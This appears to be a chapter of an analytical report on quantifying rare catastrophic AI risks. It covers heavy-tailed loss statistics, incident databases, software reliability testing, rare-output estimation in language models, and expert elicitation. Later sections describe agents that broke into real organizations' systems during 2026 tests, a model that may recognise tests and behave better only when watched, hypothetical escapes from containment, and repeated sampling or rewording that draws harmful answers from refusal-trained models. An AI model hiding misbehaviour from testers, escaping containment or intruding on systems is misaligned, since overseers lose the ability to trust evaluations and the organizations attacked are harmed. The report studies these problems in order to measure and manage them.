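A risk estimate also needs the size of the damage, and a record of many events can be as misleading about size as an empty one. In another invented example, every AI incident costs at least $1 million, and the probability that it costs more than *x* million is *x*^−1.2. This is a power law with a tail exponent, α, of 1.2, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

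The mean of this distribution is α/(α − 1), or $6 million. Half the incidents cost less than $1.8 million. One in 100 costs more than $46 million, and these account for 46% of the mean. A record of 50 incidents has a 61% chance of containing no incident that large. The losses in such a record average about $3.2 million, roughly half the true mean, and an analyst could not tell from the record alone that this average is too low.

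The analyst could estimate α from the whole record, not only its largest entries, and use it to calculate the mean. With 50 incidents, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.17. An α one standard error above 1.2 gives a mean of $3.7 million, and one standard error below gives $34 million. If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average tends to keep rising as more incidents are recorded.

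In a heavy-tailed distribution with an α of about 1.13, the top fifth of cases account for four-fifths of the total. According to Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, an analyst would need 10^14 observations to estimate the mean of such a distribution as reliably as 30 observations estimate the mean of a normal distribution. They advise treating anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

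Wars have much heavier tails than that. Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths, scaled the deaths to today's population, and found an α of about 0.63. That implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They capped deaths at 7.2 billion, the world population at the time, then rescaled the data so that the cap became infinite, fitted a power-law tail, and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths, they calculated a mean of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million.

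To check whether gaps in the historical record affect this result, Cirillo and Taleb randomly deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts in each of 100,000 trials. α stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. This doesn't test the extrapolation, however. The additional deaths come mostly from wars deadlier than any on record, and the worst so far killed 19% of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb assume that the curve keeps its shape from 19% to 100%, which could be too pessimistic or, now that nuclear weapons exist, too optimistic.

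### Forecasts of a single number

*On Single Point Forecasts* came out of a dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had complained that governments were acting on unreliable data and that forecasts of deaths had failed. Taleb and his co-authors replied that the forecasts would have been worthless even if they had come true. Cirillo and Taleb had studied 72 past pandemics and found an α below 1, so there was no stable average to forecast. Small errors in a growth rate also lead to large errors in a forecast. An outbreak growing continuously at 10% a day multiplies about 400-fold in 60 days, and one growing at 12% more than 1,300-fold.

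They recommend studying the tail and acting early. For dangers that multiply and threaten a whole system, they want "evidence of no harm" before anyone relaxes precautions. They also dismiss forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities, as a way to assess such dangers.

Philip Tetlock, who built a research program on those tournaments, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). They say the program never claimed to measure tail risks. Its organizers chose questions that would resolve soon, so that forecasters got quick feedback. They also chose events they expected to have a probability between 10% and 90%, so that the questions were neither too hard for anyone to improve on nor so easy that everyone would get them right. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that training probably helps less as events get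 rarer, and that nobody knows where it stops helping. But they argue that precaution also needs probabilities, because without them anyone who can invent a worst case can block any technology. They roughly estimate that, to catch 84% of real threats, good forecasters would also raise the alarm in half of the harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters in two-thirds.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, respond with a formula. Let *P*(*K*) be the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold *K*. The expected loss from events beyond the threshold is

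*K* × *P*(*K*) + the integral of *P*(*x*) from *K* to infinity

A tournament can test only the probability in the first term. For the invented AI incidents, that probability is 1% and the threshold is $46 million, so the first term is $0.46 million per incident. The full amount is $2.8 million, about six times as much, because it also includes how far losses go past the threshold. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about the 1% without knowing anything about the size of those further losses.

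The mathematics is right, and it matters for AI because many forecasting questions ask only whether some threshold will be crossed. But we still have to choose among warnings. Taleb and his co-authors admit that some risk claims are frivolous, and they limit their advice to dangers that multiply. Applying that rule to AI still requires judging likelihood. Self-copying malware meets the rule and a chatbot's bad medical advice mostly doesn't, but someone has to decide how plausible it is that an AI system would copy itself across the internet.

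### The dismal theorem

Heavy tails can also disrupt cost-benefit analysis. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman asked how much society should give up today to have slightly more in the future. An extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones, so the answer depends on how poor people might be in the future.

Suppose an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable each time consumption falls tenfold. Suppose also that a tenfold fall has a probability of 1 in 100, and that each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. The tenfold fall then adds 100 × 1/100 = 1 to the expected value of a future dollar, the hundredfold fall adds 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10, and the thousandfold fall adds 100. The sum grows without limit, so society should apparently pay any price to move one dollar into the future. Weitzman called his general version of this result the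 dismal theorem.

The theorem assumes that the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, that consumption has no minimum above zero, and that the probability of terrible outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse to offset this increase in value. Weitzman had a good argument for the last assumption. Even if economic growth follows a normal distribution, people have to estimate its spread from limited data, and averaging over all the spreads it might have produces a distribution with a power-law tail. He recognized that a minimum level of consumption would make the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows.

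William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed that the choice of distribution can dominate such an analysis, but objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He argued that it implies society would pay an unlimited amount to remove a vanishingly small chance of extinction, and people do not behave that way. If extinction counts as a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is finite too.

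Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite the theorem as proof that cost-benefit analysis is an error for existential risks. Given Nordhaus's objection, that claim is too strong, but it is still reasonable to heed Weitzman's more practical warning that a cost-benefit figure for a catastrophe may mostly reflect the analyst's choice of a worst case. Cirillo and Taleb's war estimate is fairly robust to that choice, since raising their cap from 7.2 to 9 billion people only moves the mean from 36.9 to 40.4 million.

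### What survivors cannot observe

No one can find human extinction in the historical record, because it would leave no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy their observers, such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

The calculation in *Anthropic Shadow* uses Bayes's rule. A catastrophe had probability *P* in some past period, and humanity would have survived it with probability *Q*. Given that people exist now, the probability that it happened is

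*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (*P*) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*), half of all worlds suffer the catastrophe, but only one in eleven of the worlds that still have people (about 9%) has it in its past. Survivors who took 9% as the true frequency would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If the catastrophe always kills everyone, there are never survivors to observe it, however common it is. The effect disappears for disasters that leave nearly everyone alive, so it hardly matters for an AI disaster that kills a million people.

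The formula is correct, but it may not justify correcting the record. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) imagines a long line of generations, each of which risks a supervolcanic eruption that may be fatal. Jack, who lives late in the line, knows *Q* and counts the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas concludes that Jack should trust the frequency he observes if the record is long enough, because survival over so many generations is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, and this evidence cancels the supposed bias.

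The algebra is short. The probability of *k* eruptions in *n* generations, none of them fatal, is proportional to

(*PQ*)^*k* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*)

Jack knows *Q*, so the factor *Q*^*k* is the same for every value of *P* and drops out of the comparison. The rest is the ordinary formula for *k* events in *n* trials, which is highest at *P* = *k*/*n*. Jack would get a correction only if he treated his survival as given and ignored it as evidence about *P*.

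A commenter, Trammell, gives a smaller example in the discussion under Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper. In it, someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk should fall from 50% to 36%, the same as if the event were rain and the year had been dry. In both cases, the past frequency of zero underestimates the probability of the event, but an ordinary Bayesian prior corrects this. Lukas Finnveden replied that with two inhabited planets, one theory of how to reason about one's own existence gives 38.5% instead, though he doubted that the difference could ever be large.

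*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, which by the 3/*n* rule puts an upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 a year on the risk of natural extinction. If the anthropic shadow were real, this record could not be used to estimate the risk of events that kill everyone. Thomas's argument that it can still be used seems stronger. However, the record doesn't help estimate the risk from AI, which was absent for nearly all of those years.

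### AI incident records

Several organizations keep lists of smaller AI failures. The editors of the AI Incident Database take published reports, many of them news stories, and group them by incident, meaning an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that sorts news articles automatically. These lists help analysts find risk scenarios they would otherwise miss, but as of 2026 they are still a poor basis for estimating how often failures occur.

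One problem is that the lists count incidents but not the uses of AI that went well. If the number of recorded incidents doubles, AI might have become more dangerous, people might have used it twice as much, or journalists might have reported a larger share of incidents. For example, if the number of incidents stays at 1,000 a year but the share reported rises from 10% to 20%, the lists gain 200 entries a year instead of 100.

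Selective reporting also distorts how severe incidents appear. If 10,000 minor harms and 10 deaths occur in a year, and the press covers every death but only 1% of the minor harms, a list based on press reports contains 100 minor harms and 10 deaths. Deaths make up 9% of the entries but only 0.1% of the events. The list can instead understate the severity of security failures, which companies have reasons to keep quiet.

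It is also unclear what counts as one incident. When AI agents under test broke into real organizations' systems in 2026, an editor could have counted each case once, once per victim, or once per agent. And a list of incidents involving AI doesn't show how many would have happened anyway. A fraudster who used a chatbot might have succeeded without it, so estimating how much risk AI adds requires a baseline risk that the lists don't contain.

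An analyst could try to fit a power law to the deaths in these lists and extend it to catastrophes. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries this with terrorism, which has far better data. Researchers had recorded more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the deaths followed a power law. Extending that power law to a death toll equal to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next 50 years.

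titotal advises against taking that number seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved current systems, while the worry is mainly about future ones.

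### Borrowed loss distributions

An analyst can also borrow a distribution from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a lookalike distribution and describes two ways to build one. The analyst can take the known distribution for an older technology, such as ordinary warehouse machinery, and mix in a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Or the analyst can start with the older technology's distribution unchanged, refit it as AI data arrive, and replace it if a statistical test shows a poor fit.

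Perrier demonstrates the idea with an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Replacing the warehouse staff with AI robots, for instance, cuts the average picking time from 10 units to 8 but adds a 2% chance of a potentially enormous delay. One version of the simulation uses a copula, a function that links separate distributions so that bad outcomes can happen together. The other version uses a Markov chain, in which each stage of the business moves between working, minor failure and major failure with set probabilities.

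| | Copula: mean loss | Copula: mean of worst 5% | Markov chain: mean loss | Markov chain: mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 129.8 |
| Some AI | 10.9 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 165.6 |
| AI at every stage | 11.8 | 63.1 | 43.9 | 210.8 |

Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss but makes the tail heavier. The table only partly supports this. In the Markov chain, the average loss rises with AI, so whether AI raises or lowers it depends on which model the analyst picks. Perrier assumed the heavier tail from the start. One of the assumed tails also looks like a mistake, because the AI forecaster's rare "extreme" errors average 3.7, while its ordinary errors average about 8 in size.

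Perrier presents the business as a toy example and did not fit any of the numbers to real AI losses. The paper explains how to build a lookalike distribution but doesn't show that any particular one resembles that of AI losses. The result still depends on the choice of reference class: warehouse machinery gives mostly small losses and a tail that the analyst has to invent, while wars give an α below 1. Data on real AI losses could eventually show which reference class fits better, and insurers' claims files may be more useful for this than news reports. But settling the question for catastrophic losses would require observing catastrophes.

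## What tests of AI systems can say about rare failures

A developer can run an AI model thousands of times before release and count the failures. Unlike the editors of an incident list, it knows how many runs there were. Aircraft makers can test flight software in the same way, and in the early 1990s researchers worked out how much testing it would take to demonstrate the failure rates required in aviation.

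### The test time needed

Software handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly and doesn't wear out as a pump does, so its failures look random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A proper test would take even longer, because one failure is too few to estimate a rate well.

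A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of suffering such a failure within 30 years.

The test takes so long because a flight computer processes about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. For any system that just meets its requirement,

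expected tests before one failure = inputs in use / acceptable probability of failure

which here is 360,000 divided by one in a billion, or 360 trillion tests. Systems that receive few inputs are much easier. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 16 days.

AI systems fall at both ends of this range. If a company plans to give an agent 1,000 jobs and accepts a 1% chance that at least one ends in disaster, it would need about 100,000 test jobs to expect one failure at the acceptable rate, which is expensive but possible. For a chatbot that will answer a billion queries, the same 1% would require 100 billion tests, a hundred times as many queries as it will answer in use, and someone would have to judge every answer.

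Extrapolating from the rate at which bugs disappear can also require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates, which implied that the program would meet the aviation requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

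Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and fixing software brings smaller gains over time. Testers usually find the bugs that cause failures most often first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

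### What prior evidence adds

A Bayesian can combine a test with other reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has none and considers every failure rate equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A clean test of 1,000 hours therefore gives even odds of another 1,000 clean hours, but only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of another million.

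For an observer with prior beliefs, the formula becomes

[(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]^*a*

where *a* and *b* describe those beliefs, and setting *t*₀ to zero gives the probability before the test. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone must believe beforehand for 1,000 clean hours to give even odds of another million. One solution is *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837. But this observer already gave the system a 46% chance of running a million hours before the test began, and the test only raised it to 50%. In their other example, the starting probability is even closer to 50%.

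The prior can come from the developer's track record. If a method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that the next system will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%. Suppose the alternative to success is a system that fails once in 10,000 hours on average. That system would pass a 1,000-hour test nine times out of ten, so passing raises the probability of success only from 86% to 87%. If the alternative were a system that fails every 100 hours, passing the same test would raise the probability to nearly 100%. Testing is good at exposing unreliable systems but can't distinguish a fairly reliable one from an extremely reliable one.

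Adding a second, separately written program to catch the first one's mistakes helps less than it would if the two failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which programs by different teams failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. The same could happen when one AI model checks another, so multiplying their error rates could understate the chance that both fail. Multiplying the failure rates of two reactor pumps has the same problem if a single flood can stop both.

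According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, even though another part of the standard recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, took the more practical approach of not letting anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate therefore also needed separate protection. An AI risk model could similarly cap the reliability it assumes for safeguards, however well they perform in tests.

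### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

These limits apply to testers who only watch a system run. AI developers can also change the inputs, look inside the model and read off the probability it gives to each possible output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) examines whether such access lets a tester estimate probabilities too small to find by sampling.

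The researchers used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They wanted to estimate how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice for what comes next. They picked tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and measured the true rates by running about 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

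One approach was importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately draws inputs that favor the rare event and then corrects for the bias. If *p*(*x*) is an input's normal probability and *q*(*x*) its probability under the new scheme, each success counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. Suppose the triggering inputs normally turn up once in 10 million draws, and the new scheme makes each of them 100,000 times more likely, so that they turn up once in 100. The 65,536 runs should then contain about 655 successes, each counting as 1/100,000, and the average over all runs comes to 1 in 10 million, which is the true rate. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs would find nothing 99% of the time.

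Triggering inputs are hard to find. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to see how changing each token would affect the target's score. One version treated the tokens separately. Another took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that matter only in combination. The random walk did better on the larger models.

Their other approach can work without finding any triggering input. It records the model's internal state just before the output for each of the 65,536 runs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This creates about 4 billion artificial states, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. For instance, they could tend to take extreme values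 together.

Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the method that recombined states. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the top score, barely beat guessing the same constant every time. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a formula that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, and the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the known true rates.

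Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody assessing a deployed model would know the true rates. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and a new estimator. The estimator is based on splitting, an older technique that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A simplified version might start with 1,000 internal states, keep the 100 that come closest to producing the target, make varied copies until there are 1,000 again, and repeat. If a tenth of the states survive each round and it takes nine rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion.

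In their tests, on models of the same three sizes, the best method depended on how overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat the recombined states on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. The recombined states could do better when underestimates counted much more, because their estimates tended to be too high. If the estimate is a factor in a risk calculation, a zero makes the whole product zero, so an assessor would usually prefer a method that overestimates to one that sometimes finds nothing. But splitting varies the states according to a distribution fitted to ordinary ones, which may be wrong in the tail.

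Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single unwanted token is an artificial danger that a simple filter could block, and that the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world. They still think estimating probabilities from a model's internals is worth pursuing, because searching for examples sometimes can't work. In their example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this idea by proposing to train models to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous event that never occurs during training. That work studies networks with random weights, and its method may need changes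 to handle even partly trained ones.

### Rare answers to a single request

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. For each request, they first took one answer, made by choosing the most likely word at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

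| | Requests with a harmful answer: one try | Requests with a harmful answer: 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful answer within 10,000 tries even if the model never gave one. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flags no more than a fifth as many, at least on Olmo's answers. Even so, a single try reveals little, because two models that look equally safe on one try differ by ten percentage points after 10,000.

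Taking 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers. They made a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

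Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the altered model could produce every harmful answer that the original could. But the altered model might almost never give a type of answer that makes up half of the original's harmful answers. Most estimates would then be about half the true value, and the error would not be detectable from the sample. The check against 10,000 ordinary samples is reassuring for probabilities near 1 in 10,000, but a comparable check for 1 in a billion would require too many samples to be practical.

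*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses rare-event estimation to calculate how often ordinary prompts would lead ten open-weight and two frontier models to consume extreme amounts of resources. Extreme resource use is easier to measure than most catastrophic behaviors because measuring it doesn't require judging whether an answer is harmful.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small sample

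Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of one request at a time, but a deployed model receives millions of different requests, including some riskier than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how risky the riskiest will be. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, and they extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test.

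Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. They give each query a score of −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its elicitation probability. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

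Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the worst of the 1,000 had been measured at 10^−4.5, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.3%, nearly six times lower.

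Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested two of its Claude models from 2024 along with the base versions. They had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly, instead of sampling and judging whole answers.

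The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. So the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

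In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from another Claude model and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. In three cases out of four, the forecasts were right about whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. This is encouraging because the team only included substances for which 100 queries had all stayed below 50%, which are the cases where a developer would want a forecast.

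The extrapolation assumes that the Gumbel shape continues beyond the data, and that the test queries and later queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption for extrapolations up to a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use is a factor of a million, which they say is not feasible for them to check. They did not test the second assumption, and they note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

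*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model until Gumbel forecasts of its worst performance become accurate. Predictable failures would make risk easier to calculate. But if a developer trains a model to fit the forecasts, the good fit is no longer independent evidence that the forecasting method works, so the developer would need to check the method on new kinds of tasks.

### Why test runs differ from real use

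The chance variation in a test is easier to quantify than how well the result applies to other conditions. Suppose a laboratory switches off an agent's safeguards, runs it 100 times, and sees it take a forbidden action on the internet in 8 runs. The 95% interval for the underlying rate is roughly 4% to 15%. That interval applies only to the same agent on the same mix of tasks with the safeguards off, not to the agent with its safeguards on, other tasks, or users who push it toward the forbidden action. Even under the tested conditions, the interval may be too narrow. If the laboratory ran ten tasks ten times each and all 8 failures came from one task, it saw failures in only one task out of ten, and the 95% interval for the share of tasks that produce such failures is about 0.3% to 45%.

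Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of those in use, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. AI developers can try to imitate real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it will receive in use. These estimates become less precise as the behavior gets rarer.

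Failure rates measured in ordinary use don't predict how often a system will fail under attack. An attacker who finds a prompt that would appear once in a billion ordinary conversations can use it at will. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. An attacker can also repeat a request. If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent tries have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

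Changing a system also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time. A developer who retrains a model to remove a failure faces the same problem, and failure-free runs of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Unlike flight software, an AI model might recognize a test and behave better because of it. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and misbehaves only in situations it classifies as real. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognizes every test, no number of clean runs is informative. The tester therefore needs to estimate how often the model recognizes tests, and the bound is no more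 reliable than that estimate.

Wu and Hilton suggest that a tester could get around this by defining a range of inputs wide enough to include, with some tiny probability, anything the model might receive in use, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action across the whole range. If the model takes such an action only when it detects a clue that a tester could never guess, methods that search for examples will fail, as they do with the cryptographic hash. A method based on the model's internals might still work, but so far researchers have tried such methods mainly on small models and single tokens.

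Tests can also be dangerous. Testers who give an agent harmful tasks assume that the test environment will contain it. If containment fails in 1 run in 10,000, multiplying that rate by the 8% rate of forbidden actions in the example above gives 8 harmful escapes per million runs. But the two failures are probably not independent, because an agent that takes forbidden actions may also be the one most likely to find a gap in containment. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more cautious calculation that counts every violated assumption as a failure, which here gives 1 in 10,000. Even that figure is too low if it comes from runs in which no agent was trying to escape. Containment can fail in practice, as it did when agents broke into real organizations' systems during tests in 2026, so an assessor should give it a failure probability like any other safeguard.

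## How experts' probabilities are collected, combined and checked

A developer can test whether a model writes working attack code, but cannot test how many criminals will want to use it, or how often an AI agent that escapes its test environment would go on to do serious damage. To estimate such numbers, analysts mostly ask people. Expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. It is meant to avoid a common problem in meetings, where the most senior person speaks first and everyone else adjusts their answers to match.

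### Delphi and IDEA

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each expert answers the same questions privately and gives reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and the arguments of experts outside that range. The experts answer again, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds are complete. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed the range considerably.

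The range of experts' estimates can narrow without becoming more accurate. An expert may move toward the median because the others' reasons were convincing or because they dislike being the odd one out, and readers can't tell which from the final numbers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025. They rated 24 kinds of risk. If business continues as usual, they thought, 18 of the 24 each have more than a 10% probability of a catastrophe within five years, meaning for instance over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Five stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures, including weapons and cyberattacks. (Researchers have also used a Delphi panel to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in particular.)

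Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first look into the question and answer it alone. They then see everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator leads an open discussion to find out whether they understood the question differently or know different facts. The experts don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the analyst averages these second answers.

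To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes experts consider them before they settle on a best guess. But experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert expects between 2 and 20 criminal groups to try a certain attack, with a best guess of 5, and is 60% confident in the range. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 0.5 to 27.5. If the lowest value were 1, this method would give a lower end of −1 groups. Using a logarithmic scale, which stretches ratios instead of differences, avoids negative values. It turns the original range into 1.3 to 40, with an upper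 end almost 50% higher than the first method gives.

The probability of a one-time event needs only the first three parts, because no later observation could show whether the "true" probability was inside the range.

### Weighting experts by their record

IDEA usually weights every expert equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at TU Delft, proposed in his classical model that experts be weighted by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The experts answer ten or more of these, drawn from the same field as the real questions. For each one they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in the respective bins over many questions.

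The model tests each expert's actual shares against those targets. If *s* is the share that fell in a bin, *p* the target share and *N* the number of seed questions, the test statistic is

2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For example, two invented experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall in Ana's four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives her a statistic of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. They fall in Ben's bins 3, 2, 3 and 2 times, so his 90% ranges missed half of them, and he gets a statistic of 10.6 and a score of 0.014.

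The model weights each expert by this score multiplied by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if Ben's ranges were twice as informative as Ana's, her weight would be about 30 times his. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' individual distributions.

Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the model in 2017. The weighted combination beat equal weighting on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies, as expected, since those same questions had set the weights. They then set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the combination on the rest. It still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. This is good evidence that the weights reflect real differences between experts, though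 Cooke was reviewing his own method.

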